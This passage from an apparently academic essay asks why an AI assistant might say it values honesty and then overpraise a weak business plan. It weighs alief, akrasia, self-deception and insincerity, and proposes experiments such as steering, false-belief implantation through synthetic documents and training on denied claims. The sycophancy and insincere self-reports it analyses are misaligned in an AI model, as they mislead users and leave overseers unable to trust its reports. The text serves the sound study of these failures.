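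The argument depends most on its claim about intentions. Many current models also learn from images, so an argument about text-only training doesn't cover them. Herrmann and Levinstein criticise the related inference that a model can't represent what is true because it was trained to predict text. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people often form true beliefs because these are useful. This shows that models' training doesn't rule out the representations that communicative intentions would need, though it doesn't show that models have such intentions.

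Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, ascribe a full range of attitudes to ChatGPT, including beliefs, desires and intentions. They begin with ordinary observations, such as that it understands a question about the capital of France, and infer the rest from the connections between such capacities. They reject the argument that a model is "just" a text predictor, because being a text predictor doesn't make it only that, any more than being a basketball player makes Michael Jordan only a basketball player.

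Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children make things up and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts and plans. Likewise, a say-do gap doesn't show that an assistant has no values. But Cappelen and Dever's positive argument is least secure in these cases, because the usual connections between saying, believing and wanting are weaker in a divided mind, so it is risky to infer one from another. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) adds that they don't explore what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be.

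Studying a model's internal mechanisms wouldn't settle the dispute between the two camps. Cappelen and Dever argue that such study can't reveal a model's mental states, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein consider the mechanisms the best place to look for them. Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that disputes about models' abilities stem from deeper disagreements about the nature of language and thought.

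### Saying something and not believing it

Models might understand that asserting something normally commits a speaker to believing it, whatever the models themselves believe. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true but is absurd to assert. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences of this kind, each with and without reasoning. Eleven were open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5.

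The researchers told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely made 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed". The models generally rated "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" as less sensible than an ordinary sentence but more sensible than an outright contradiction. People rank the three in the same order. Rewording the second half of the sentence made little difference for most models.

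The models also accepted the sentence more often when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding her own comment. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The same change of setting raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgments by thinking about what a speaker in Robin's position would say. They described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to use various sentences in each. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked how likely it was that Robin was in each situation. The two sets of answers should fit the rule

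P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, the last term is zero, and hearing the sentence should rule that situation out. In one of the situations, Robin has checked something and found it to be so, but a feeling makes her believe otherwise. Zheng and colleagues compare her to someone on a glass skywalk who has good evidence that it is safe and still expects it to give way. Most of the models predicted that a speaker in this situation would say "It is not safe" and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when they were given the sentence they had predicted she would not say, they treated this situation as a possible explanation of it.

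Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent across all 12 situations, and reasoning made mismatches of this kind more common in every model family. The written reasoning may explain this. When no context was given, 70 percent of the sampled reasoning chains rejected the sentence by applying a rule, often naming Moore's paradox. No chain in any setting worked out what Robin could properly assert from her evidence and beliefs. Only 3 percent distinguished belief from alief or a gut feeling.

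So the models do connect assertion with belief. Their answers reflect both an expectation that speakers say what they believe and a rule that makes Moore's sentences odd, but the models don't derive one from the other. Zheng and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and that larger commercial models may differ.

The experiment also concerned Robin's assertions, not the models' own. An assistant could recognise that "Your plan is excellent, but I don't believe it" is absurd and still tell an author "Your plan is excellent" just after scoring the plan 3 out of 10. If it knows the rule only as a fact about sentences, we have little reason to expect it to follow the rule when it gives praise.

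### Mistaken predictions

A common objection to all five concepts is that they import human psychology. The objection is serious when a concept leads us to expect something that is true of people but not of models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives one reason to expect such failures. It describes models' beliefs as depending far more on context than those of people or animals, and notes that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

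Someone who fears heights can't stop shuddering just because a guide asks her to. A developer who attributes an assistant's flattery to an alief may therefore assume that telling it to be candid will have little effect, even though a single sentence in the prompt might remove the habit. He may also expect the assistant's statements about itself to stay the same when its reactions are retrained. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the statements and reactions changed together.

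Calling a model an in-between believer implies fewer predictions, but it suggests that the mixture is stable. Juliet's bias will probably be the same next week, whereas new instructions could make a half-honest assistant consistently honest or dishonest. This leaves open whether the resulting assistant would be the same holder of attitudes.

A fragmented belief should respond to a reminder. Egan's friend in the power cut only needed to recall that computers use electricity. A reminder may not change the behavior of a model that already represents a plan as poor but doesn't act on that assessment.

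Calling an assistant akratic could cause a more dangerous mistake, because it implies that the assistant's judgment is sound and it only fails to act on it. If the written judgment is just a phrase that training rewarded, it poorly predicts what the assistant will do under pressure.

The models in Blandfort and Pawar's study predicted their own behaviour better after receiving a record of their past behaviour. A developer who thought of a model as self-deceived might see no point in showing it such a record, because self-deceived people tend to resist evidence about themselves.

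Avoiding all five concepts would prevent these mistakes, but we would lose a valuable way to predict and correct what AI systems do. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that puts a patient's pills in a drawer. Someone then secretly moves them. If we say that the robot thinks the pills are still there, we can predict that it will go to the drawer, tell others to look in it and ask who moved the pills. Without a word like "thinks", we would have to list these predictions separately, and the list wouldn't help us work out what else the robot might do. Similarly, a developer who knows only that an assistant endorses honesty and praises weak plans can't tell whether to change its habits, connect its information or reward it for carrying out its decisions.

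One compromise is to borrow Schwitzgebel's asterisk. "Akrasia*" could mean that a system reaches a judgment of a kind that usually controls its replies, acts against it, and would have followed it if the stakes had been higher. Using the term would not imply free will or regret. But Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk from "belief*", and people who also dropped it from "akrasia*" would soon expect the assistant to feel regret.

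## Which entity would be divided: the network, the conversation or the character

Acting against a judgment is akrasia, with or without an asterisk, only if the same agent judges and acts. If Ana thinks honesty comes first and Ben flatters his customers, neither has a divided mind. The other accounts also need a single subject. Juliet's egalitarian and racist dispositions would need no special description if they belonged to two different professors, and neither would Lewis's two maps of Princeton if they belonged to two different people.

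Language models make it hard to say what counts as one agent, because the same network takes part in many conversations at once and can sound like a different person in each. Philosophers call this the individuation problem, the question of which of a model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that the problem arises even for someone who regards talk of a model's mental states as a useful fiction. The main candidates for the agent are the trained network, the single conversation and the character.

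### The network

If the attitudes belong to the network, a claim to be honest made to one user and a false compliment given to another can conflict within a single mind, because the same parameters produce both.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a "quasi-agent", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, but that this agent isn't the model itself. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons. A model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, as an agent does when it learns something. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. Choosing the hardware instead would meet the first objection, but a conversation may pass through servers in several states, and one chip may process many conversations at once.

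The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar conclusion from interpretationism. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. They think a whole model fails this test but a single conversation can pass it, because a conversation tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals its prompt sets.

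If the demand for coherence meant always choosing the more coherent subject, it would turn every divided mind into two undivided ones. Juliet, for example, could be split into an egalitarian who debates and a racist who grades, each more coherent than she is. Goldstein and Lederman's further requirement that we not divide a system too finely helps prevent this, but it also means that a network's inconsistency doesn't by itself show that it is more than one subject. We also have to ask how its conflicting states are connected. Juliet remembers her arguments for equality while she grades, whereas a network in one conversation normally has no access to what was said in another.

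### The conversation

Beckmann and Butlin use the term "virtual instance" for a network as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. Chalmers prefers the "thread", which continues even if the developer switches the conversation to a different model halfway through.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything lasts through a conversation in the way a mind would have to. A forum post on his argument, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, quotes him comparing an AI companion to Frodo Baggins, since we can talk about either character but no persisting thing in the world corresponds to it. In his view, little more than the transcript connects one step of the conversation to the next.

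Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores intermediate results for each token, which attention retrieves later. In Llama 3 70B, the number of such links available when the network processes the 101st token is

8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

Some of these links carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a state representing "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended with "starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after the words "His hunger", it would have received those words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a change of model brings a new mind into the conversation, while on Chalmers's view the same thread continues.

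In the original flattery example, the avowal, the score and the praise are all in one conversation with one model, so both views attribute them to one subject. If the avowal came from another user's conversation, it would strictly belong to a different subject, but it would still be evidence. Just as breaking one glass from a batch shows that the others are fragile, an avowal in one conversation suggests that the flattering conversation would have produced the same avowal if the user had asked.

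### The character

Shanahan describes conversation with a chatbot as role play, which lets us say that the character "believes" something without ascribing human traits to the network. An actor can play an honest man in the afternoon and a flatterer in the evening without having conflicting attitudes. Similarly, a network that plays both characters in different conversations need not have a split attitude.

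Marks and colleagues single out one role, the Assistant. In their persona selection model, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code may also start expressing a wish to harm people, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. They consider it questionable to ascribe beliefs and values to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a novel.

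It is unclear whether the Assistant character explains everything an AI assistant does. On one view, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. On another, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. If the Assistant sincerely values honesty but a shoggoth produces insincere praise for its own ends, there are two agents and neither is divided. On the operating-system view, only the character could be divided.

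Even then, an inconsistent character isn't always a divided one. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. Readers conclude that Doyle lost track, not that Watson was confused. A model that writes an honest line and later a flattering one may also have lost track of its character. The character itself would be divided if the model consistently portrayed the Assistant as someone who values honesty and can't bear to disappoint people. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the view that personas are fictional characters and rejects the idea that the model has their mental states. On that view, the division would exist only in the fiction, but the bad advice given to the person who wrote the business plan would be real.

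There is some evidence that a model's values belong to its character. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues on an internal direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the same direction became strongly active for phishing.

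A character can also change within a conversation. According to *The Assistant Axis*, post-training moves a model towards its usual persona but ties it there only loosely. In one of that study's conversations, a user gradually led Qwen 3 32B to talk about its own experience until it claimed to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation like this and altered the stored results for the model's earlier replies without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the altered one always called itself a language model. Beckmann and Butlin call the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that a character persists partly through stored results that don't appear in the transcript.

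Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways to count minds by character. On the instance-persona view, a conversation contains a new mind whenever the character changes. On the model-persona view, one Assistant is present in all the conversations where a given model plays it. Both views need a way to distinguish a new character from a passing mood. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three stable regions in the space of a model's internal states: the Assistant, an evil persona and a persona that claims to be conscious. None of these is a flatterer, so for now it is more plausible that one character both professes honesty and flatters than that a second character takes over to flatter.

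Those who see the conversation as the entity that would be divided can point to Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. People usually say that the same man survived with a different character. A new persona likewise keeps access to everything its predecessor stored in the conversation. On pauldfr's blog, a commenter addressed as Simon suspects that people talk about personas because they are misguidedly looking for one set of beliefs for the whole model, when each conversation has its own.

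The model-persona view also implies that one mind can believe something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison makes the view easier to accept, but it also implies that the mind isn't divided. A woman who believed in Santa Claus at five and doesn't at forty has changed her mind, and her two beliefs were never in conflict.

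### Beliefs on separate branches

An experiment by Smolin and Wilder gives some idea of how much a model's beliefs depend on the conversation. They took 30 cases from each of three domains, such as patients who might have kidney disease, and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without committing to a number. The five pieces of reasoning differed because of sampling. Smolin and Wilder then branched each one into several separate requests for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

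If *B* is the variance between pieces of reasoning and *W* is the variance among answers that follow the same piece, the share of the variation due to the reasoning is

*B* / (*B* + *W*)

If different reasoning typically moves the estimate for a patient by 10 percentage points, and repeated answers after the same reasoning also vary by 10 points, then *B* and *W* are both 0.01 and the share is 0.5. The typical share was about 0.5, so two branches with the same reasoning tended to agree more than two that shared only the patient.

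The figure leaves out differences between patients on which all the branches might agree, such as that one is probably ill and another probably healthy, so it doesn't mean that half of a belief resides in the conversation. Smolin and Wilder tested this shared part by repeating their predictions across branches. Reports made after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another about the same case, but evidence from the same reasoning generally predicted better, sometimes much better. They conclude that it can be useful to distinguish an individual instance's beliefs from the model's.

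So these beliefs depend partly on what all the instances have in common and partly on what each has written. But what the instances have in common doesn't show that they are a single subject. Two doctors with the same training who read the same file will often agree, and we don't infer that they share a mind. The experiment also concerned factual estimates and didn't change the model's character, so it can't show whether values belong to the network or the persona.

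In the flattery example, the low score is probably more specific to that conversation than the avowal of honesty is. The assistant might have reasoned differently in another run and given the plan 5 out of 10, whereas it would endorse honesty in many conversations if asked.

### Which accounts need a single conversation

Suppose the assistant tells one user that it values honesty and praises another user's weak plan, with no notes shared between the two conversations. The accounts of alief, in-between belief and akrasia differ in whether they can still apply to this case.

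| Account | Avowal and praise in separate conversations |
|---|---|
| Alief | Possible, if the flattering conversation also has the belief and would state it when asked |
| In-between belief | Possible, since it depends on what the assistant would do in various situations |
| Fragmented belief | Possible only if one network or character is the subject of both conversations |
| Akrasia | Needs a judgment about this reply, held while the assistant gives it |
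| Epistemic akrasia | Needs the belief and the judgment against it at the same time |
| Self-deception | Needs the subject that makes the avowal to have evidence against it |

In-between belief depends least on which entity is the subject. Even a single conversation that never mentions values can be disposed both to endorse honesty and to flatter. Fragmentation depends more on the choice. If each conversation is its own subject, two conversations with different information are like two people who have read different books, and the account applies only where information in one part of a conversation fails to reach another part.

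Treating the network as the subject doesn't make the akrasia model fit. Conversations don't change the network's parameters, so a judgment the assistant reaches in one conversation isn't stored in the network for it to violate in another. The two conversations share a general tendency to judge that way. To be akratic, the assistant would have to reach its judgment in the conversation where it praises the plan, or have some way to carry the judgment there.

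### An agent that keeps notes

Memory across sessions could make it possible to ascribe two conflicting attitudes to one agent. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli points out that two different prompts alone may lead a model to call a piece of software vulnerable and then deny that its analysis supports this, which is not evidence of akrasia. He requires both states to play a role in the agent's continuing activity. The agent should rely on its conclusion in further reasoning and action, and its judgment that the analysis doesn't support the conclusion should affect how it reports the result, whether it asks for verification and what it says when asked whether the matter is settled.

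An assistant might help a founder for several weeks and save notes between sessions. On Monday it writes that honesty matters more to it than pleasing people. On Tuesday it scores her plan 3 out of 10, notes that it should tell her so, and praises the plan. If it only recites Monday's note when someone asks about its values, the stated commitment plays no part in its work. But on Wednesday the notes might lead it to give her investor a cautious forecast and request an outside review, while it still assures her that the plan is excellent and softens every document she will read. Its commitment to honesty and its readiness to please would then both shape one continuing project. By Agolli's standard, there would be a good case for ascribing both to one agent.

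But shared notes aren't enough. Two nurses on different shifts can share a chart and act on each other's entries, but they remain two people. For Monday's note to work as the agent's own commitment, the agent has to treat it as a reason to correct Tuesday's praise, not just as information about what an earlier session said.

The views about conversations also differ on this case. Chalmers ties his quasi-agents to memory threads based on conversations, so an agent that carries its memory forward might count as one thread. Beckmann and Butlin allow that a virtual instance can survive a move between servers, because the same model can rebuild almost the same internal states from the full transcript, but it can't do this from a few lines of notes. On their virtual instance view, the founder may have dealt with a series of short-lived minds that shared notes, and Wednesday's mind may have broken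 a promise that only Monday's had made.

Agolli argues against forcing an agent's conclusions and self-assessments to agree. This argument would hold even if the conclusions and self-assessments were outputs of two processes rather than attitudes of one agent.

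## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Whichever entity holds the attitudes, several explanations can fit the same say-do gap. To choose between them, researchers have to change something about an assistant or its situation and see what else changes. Six interventions suit the assistant that says honesty comes first and then overpraises a weak business plan:

- **More reasoning:** it reasons for longer before it replies.
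- **Training:** it learns either from evidence against flattery or from repeated pairings of hopeful messages with candid replies.
- **Plainer words:** the facts about the author stay the same, but the message loses its emotional wording.
- **Judgment first:** it writes what it should tell her just before it replies.
- **Another's log:** it assesses a log of its own reviews, and elsewhere the same log under another model's name.
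- **Steering:** researchers steer one internal state, such as the one behind the avowal, and measure the other.

| Explanation | More reasoning | Training | Plainer words | Judgment first | Another's log | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alief | Less praise | Pairing works better | Less praise | Same praise | Same verdict | Move separately |
| In-between belief | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
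| Fragmented belief | Less praise | Both work, but only where trained | Less praise if they prompt the low verdict | Less praise | Harsher on the other until reminded | Linked in some situations |
| Akrasia | Same praise | Pairing works better | Same praise | Same praise | Same verdict | Judgment usually moves praise |
| Self-deception | Same praise, more excuses | Resists evidence about itself | Same praise | Defends praise as honest | Harsher on the other | Weaker motive, truer avowal |
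| Random variation | Same praise | Both work | Same praise | Less praise | Same verdict | Move together |
| Mismatched questions | Same praise | Both work | Same praise | Gap disappears | Same verdict | Move separately |
| Role play | Same praise | Both work | Less praise if they suggest another role | Less praise | Same verdict | Move together |
| Insincerity | Same praise | Pairing works better | Same praise | Same praise | Harsher on the other | Move separately |
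| Ignorance of its own conduct | Same praise | Evidence corrects the avowal | Same praise | Same praise | Same verdict | Move separately |

If two explanations have the same wording in a column, that column's intervention can't tell them apart. In-between belief makes no predictions of its own, because Schwitzgebel's account describes whatever pattern of dispositions the experiments reveal.

### More reasoning

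Longer reasoning should reduce praise if the cause is alief or fragmented belief, because the assistant has more chances to override an automatic compliment or recall its low opinion of the plan. An akratic assistant has already judged that it should be candid, and more reasoning won't necessarily make it act on that judgment. A self-deceived assistant may use the extra reasoning to find excuses. Under the plainer explanations, there is no reason to expect a change, since more reasoning doesn't remove an intention to mislead or give a model knowledge of how it usually behaves.

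But an ordinary belief can also survive a lot of reasoning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with ordinary web text. For comparison, they also tried just asserting the fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions of the prompt.

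Prompting and training both led the model to use most of the facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when another model argued against a fact over several turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the trained model usually defended it. The trained model also kept most of its beliefs after a warning that it had just learned something false. Its beliefs were weakest when they contradicted basic science or history.

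Slocum and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B in the same way and gave it up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning to question six such facts. The extra reasoning had almost no effect. A model that took a position early in its reasoning rarely reversed it. A model that still praises the plan after long reasoning might therefore simply believe that the plan is good, so its praise is weak evidence of akrasia unless it also concludes in its reasoning that it should be candid.

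Probes alone wouldn't settle this either, because a standard truth probe classified many false facts from the prompt as true even though the model often abandoned them under challenge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen such beliefs by training models on documents that assumed whatever facts appeared in a special part of the prompt. The beliefs became stronger than with ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned them after repeated push-back. A test of whether an assistant believes a plan is weak should therefore include both a challenge and a task that depends on the answer.

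### Weighing truth against kindness

Reasoning can even make flattery worse. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In their task, a speaker privately gives someone's cake, poem or presentation between one and five stars, then chooses one of eight remarks. The probability of each remark is

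P(remark) ∝ exp(α · *U*), where *U* = ω₁ · truth + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · image

Truth measures how well the listener can infer the real rating from the remark, and kindness measures how high a rating she will infer. Image measures how well the remark makes the speaker appear to strike a chosen balance, φ, between kindness (0) and truthfulness (1). The ω values are the speaker's priorities, and α sets how reliably the speaker chooses the best remark.

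With no special instructions, versions that reasoned a little had a φ about 0.23 higher than versions that didn't reason. A larger reasoning budget didn't raise it further. But when the prompt asked for an assistant that wanted to make people feel good, the models put great weight on appearing kind and little on truth or on kindness itself, as Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy. The sharpest shift came with the first small amount of reasoning. Reasoning seems to help a model pursue whatever goal the prompt sets, so an experimenter has to keep that goal constant. The study tested older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, and only had them pick remarks from a list.

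The method also suggests an explanation that involves no split. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing", which follows from a single set of priorities. A researcher could estimate the weights on honesty and kindness from an assistant's judgments about what a reviewer should tell an author, then check whether they predict what the assistant tells an author in its own reviews, much as Smolin and Wilder tested one number against many answers. If the same weights fit both, the assistant is making a trade-off. If its judgments and replies need different weights, the difference measures how far its conduct departs from its judgment.

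### Evidence and repetition in training

If an assistant flatters people because of an alief, evidence that flattery harms them should do little to change its behavior, because it already accepts that it should be honest. Repeated practice at being honest should do more. The same should hold if the cause is akrasia or insincerity, since neither comes from a lack of evidence. A model that is ignorant of its own conduct should correct what it says about itself when it learns how it behaves, whereas a self-deceived model should resist doing so. If the model's beliefs are fragmented, training with evidence or practice should work only in situations like those the training covered.

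Training on denied statements can separate the effect of evidence from the effect of pairing, because a denial repeats an association while rejecting it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, came to believe the claim. According to a press report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9 percent with specific corrections added, such as who really won a race.

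The models absorbed the pairing and neglected the denial, which seems to favour association, but they also drew conclusions from what they had absorbed. In the press report, models had learned from denied stories about Ed Sheeran's sprinting. When a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds asked who would win a race against Sheeran, the models predicted that Sheeran would win by a massive margin. Mandelbaum argued that associations can't support inferences of this kind. In language models, a state can therefore form as an association would and then work like a belief, so an experiment has to test both how training changes the flattery and what the model infers afterwards.

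The wording of the denial may matter too. *gabeorosan's shortform* describes an informal experiment in which models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false, but believed the document less when a credible expert rejected it or it was attributed to a known fiction author. Mayne and colleagues found that models could also adopt behaviour from conversations labelled malicious, which is more worrying for developers. A collection of flattering replies labelled as bad examples might therefore teach an assistant to flatter.

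### Wording, reminders and other models' conduct

A researcher could replace an author's excited message about her two years of work with a plainer one: "The author has worked on the plan for two years and hopes for a favourable review." If an alief causes the assistant's praise, the plainer message should reduce it, because an alief responds to the emotional wording. If the assistant is akratic, insincere or self-deceived, the praise should change little, because the author would still be pleased by it. This is one of the few tests in the table that separates alief from akrasia, though imperfectly, because vivid wording might also strengthen an akratic assistant's temptation to please.

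If fragmentation is the right explanation, the plainer version makes a difference only if it leads the assistant to retrieve its low verdict, perhaps by resembling a request for a formal review. The answers of one model trained by Slocum and colleagues similarly depended on the task. It used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

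Asking for a judgment first gives the assistant a stronger reminder. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested 11 models with a questionnaire and a related task, either in one conversation or in separate ones. The models' stated intentions about going along with others correlated with their conduct at 0.47 in one conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. Their statements stayed fairly similar across the two set-ups (0.59), but their conduct didn't (−0.02). By contrast, models' attitudes to expressing well-calibrated confidence predicted their conduct in both set-ups (0.67 in one conversation and 0.53 in separate ones).

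Fragmentation, random variation and role play could each explain the collapse for sycophancy. If attitudes are fragmented, the stated intention may have served as a reminder. Random variation and role play also predict a closer match within one conversation, because the reply tends to fit the text before it, and the models did tend to adopt whatever policy the questionnaire had just asked them to evaluate. A researcher could test for this by first having the assistant evaluate the opposite policy, that kindness should come before candour. If this increases its flattery as much as the reminder about honesty reduces it, the assistant is probably following recent text. If only the reminder about honesty has an effect, it more likely brought up something the assistant already believed.

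One experiment is to have the assistant assess a log of its own reviews and a log of another model's for flattery. Self-deception or insincerity would give it a reason to judge the other model more harshly than itself, but an alief or a lapse of will would not. Fragmentation might also make it harsher on the other model, if it applies what it knows about flattery only to others. In that case, scoring the other model's log first should make it stricter about its own. Rewarding accuracy could help distinguish self-deception from insincerity, because an insincere assistant can give the true verdict once accuracy is rewarded.

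### Steering one state and watching the other

Steering keeps the wording of a prompt constant, so it avoids some of these problems. It can also show that self-descriptions depend on internal states. In *Don't Ask* (2026), researchers steered models along directions that probes had found for concepts such as wellbeing, and the models' numerical self-ratings moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

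Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether steering changes what models do as well as what they say. They steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured what the models said about taking risks and how much risk they took in a card game and a balloon-pumping game. The table shows the number of combinations of method, model and test in which steering had a clearly larger effect than random directions.

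| Source of the steering direction | Changed conduct | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in the games | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take risks in the games | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The instructions seem to affect both, but mostly because they mention quantities, such as flipping as many cards as possible. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed the directions for such cues, only 32 percent of the effect on behavior remained, and it could no longer be distinguished from the effect of random directions.

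Researchers have also combined a direction for self-report with one for conduct. Pushing both the same way made the models' words and actions shift together in 91 percent of cases. Reversing the self-report direction made them shift opposite ways in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. Agreement between what a model says and does is therefore weak evidence that one attitude causes both.

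Alief could explain the separation, but so could ignorance or mismatched questions. A direction built from choices in one game kept only 7 percent of its effect in the other game. It may represent something like "turn over more cards" rather than an appetite for risk. If so, the questionnaires and the games were measuring different things.

### Double dissociation

In a double dissociation, one intervention changes only the first of two states and another changes only the second. Neuropsychologists have long used this pattern as evidence that two abilities rest on separate mechanisms. A single dissociation is weaker evidence. If steering changes an assistant's avowal but not its praise, the praise may just be harder to shift. A different intervention that changes the praise but not the avowal would rule out this explanation.

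The results for risk-taking come close to this pattern, but finding separate causes doesn't establish separate attitudes, because each state must also play a part in the agent's continuing work. To test for epistemic akrasia, Agolli proposes in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that researchers change an agent's internal signal of sound reasoning while keeping the critic's warning and track record the same. If the agent is akratic, this should change which conclusions it keeps but not how it assesses them. Varying the critic's record while holding the signal fixed should then change the agent's self-assessment, but the agent should still keep the conclusions for which the signal is strong.

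In ordinary akrasia, an assistant's judgment and its replies can be only partly separate. If nothing that changed the judgment ever changed the replies, the judgment would have no authority for the assistant to violate.

### Agolli's four tests

This double dissociation is part of one of four tests that Agolli outlines. Researchers would first have to establish that a suitable signal exists, which requires separating sound reasoning from correct answers. If the customer in Agolli's auditing example did pay twice, the agent's answer was correct even though its inference from the shared identifier was defective. Sound reasoning from a falsified record can also lead to a false answer.

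The test needs sound arguments with false conclusions and defective arguments with true ones. Without them, a signal that a conclusion is correct would look exactly like a signal that the argument is sound. A correctness signal would also favour keeping the auditor's lucky answer, so it couldn't show that the agent was right to resist a warning about its reasoning. The warnings should vary independently in whether they are right, how reliable their source has been and how confidently they are worded.

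The signal must also work where the agent and its self-assessment disagree. In Agolli's example with 1,000 conclusions, the self-assessment rejects 60 sound conclusions and 880 unsound ones. If accepting an unsound conclusion counts as much as rejecting a sound one, following the signal against these rejections reduces error only if the signal is more than 880/60, or about 14.7, times as common among the sound conclusions as among the unsound ones. This is stricter than the nine times required across all 1,000 conclusions, but a signal 19 times as common still meets it.

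Another test compares three repairs and a control on a fixed set of investigations that the agent never trained on. The first version of the agent withdraws every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. The second is rewarded when its conclusions and self-assessment agree. The third gives the self-assessment the information it lacked but keeps its checks independent. The control has no incentive for agreement. Agolli predicts that automatic withdrawal will make the agent drop sound conclusions after misleading warnings. Rewarding agreement could help or harm, depending on whether it changes how the agent reaches conclusions or how it assesses them. Adding the missing information should reduce conflict without making the agent worse at choosing which conclusions to keep.

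The remaining test checks whether training has changed the agent's self-assessment or only what it reports. The agent might learn to approve its conclusions and still be able to find the errors in them when asked in another way. To run the same check for flattery, a researcher could train an assistant to vouch for its reviews, then ask it to underline every sentence that a stricter reviewer would delete.

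### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher gives an assistant 100 weak plans under each condition and counts how many it overpraises. All the results here are invented.

| Condition | Plans overpraised |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 60 |
| More reasoning | 57 |
| Training on evidence against flattery | 55 |
| Training on candid replies | 20 |
| Plainer words | 22 |
| Judgment first | 56 |
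| Steering against the avowal of honesty | 58 |
| Steering against warmth | 25 |

With 100 plans per condition, the standard error of a difference between two rates near 60 percent is about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the drops to between 55 and 58 percent, but not the drops to 25 percent or below. Suppose also that steering against the avowal reduces the avowal from 97 percent of answers to 40 percent, while steering against warmth leaves it at 96 percent. The assistant identifies 48 of the 60 overpraising reviews when the log is labeled with its own name, and 49 when it is labeled with another model's name.

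This pattern favours alief. If the problem were fragmentation, writing the judgment first should have helped, and if the assistant were self-deceived or insincere, it should have judged the other model more harshly. Akrasia fits several of the results but doesn't easily explain why plainer words had an effect or why steering the avowal didn't change the praise. The researcher would also want to steer the judgment about this particular reply, because it matters more for akrasia than a general avowal does. Alief doesn't fit perfectly either, since more reasoning should have helped a little.

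She can make the comparison more exact by estimating how probable each result is under each account. If plainer words would reduce praise with probability 0.8 under alief and 0.3 under akrasia, and steering would fail with probability 0.7 under alief and 0.2 under akrasia, the two results together favour alief by

(0.8 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 9.3

provided they are independent. A result that both accounts make equally probable contributes a factor of 1, however striking it is. This is why the praise that continued after a written judgment doesn't help her choose between them.

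If writing the judgment first had reduced the count to 15 and plainer words had left it at 58, fragmentation would be a better explanation, provided a statement in favour of kindness didn't have an equally large opposite effect.

### Models that recognise a test

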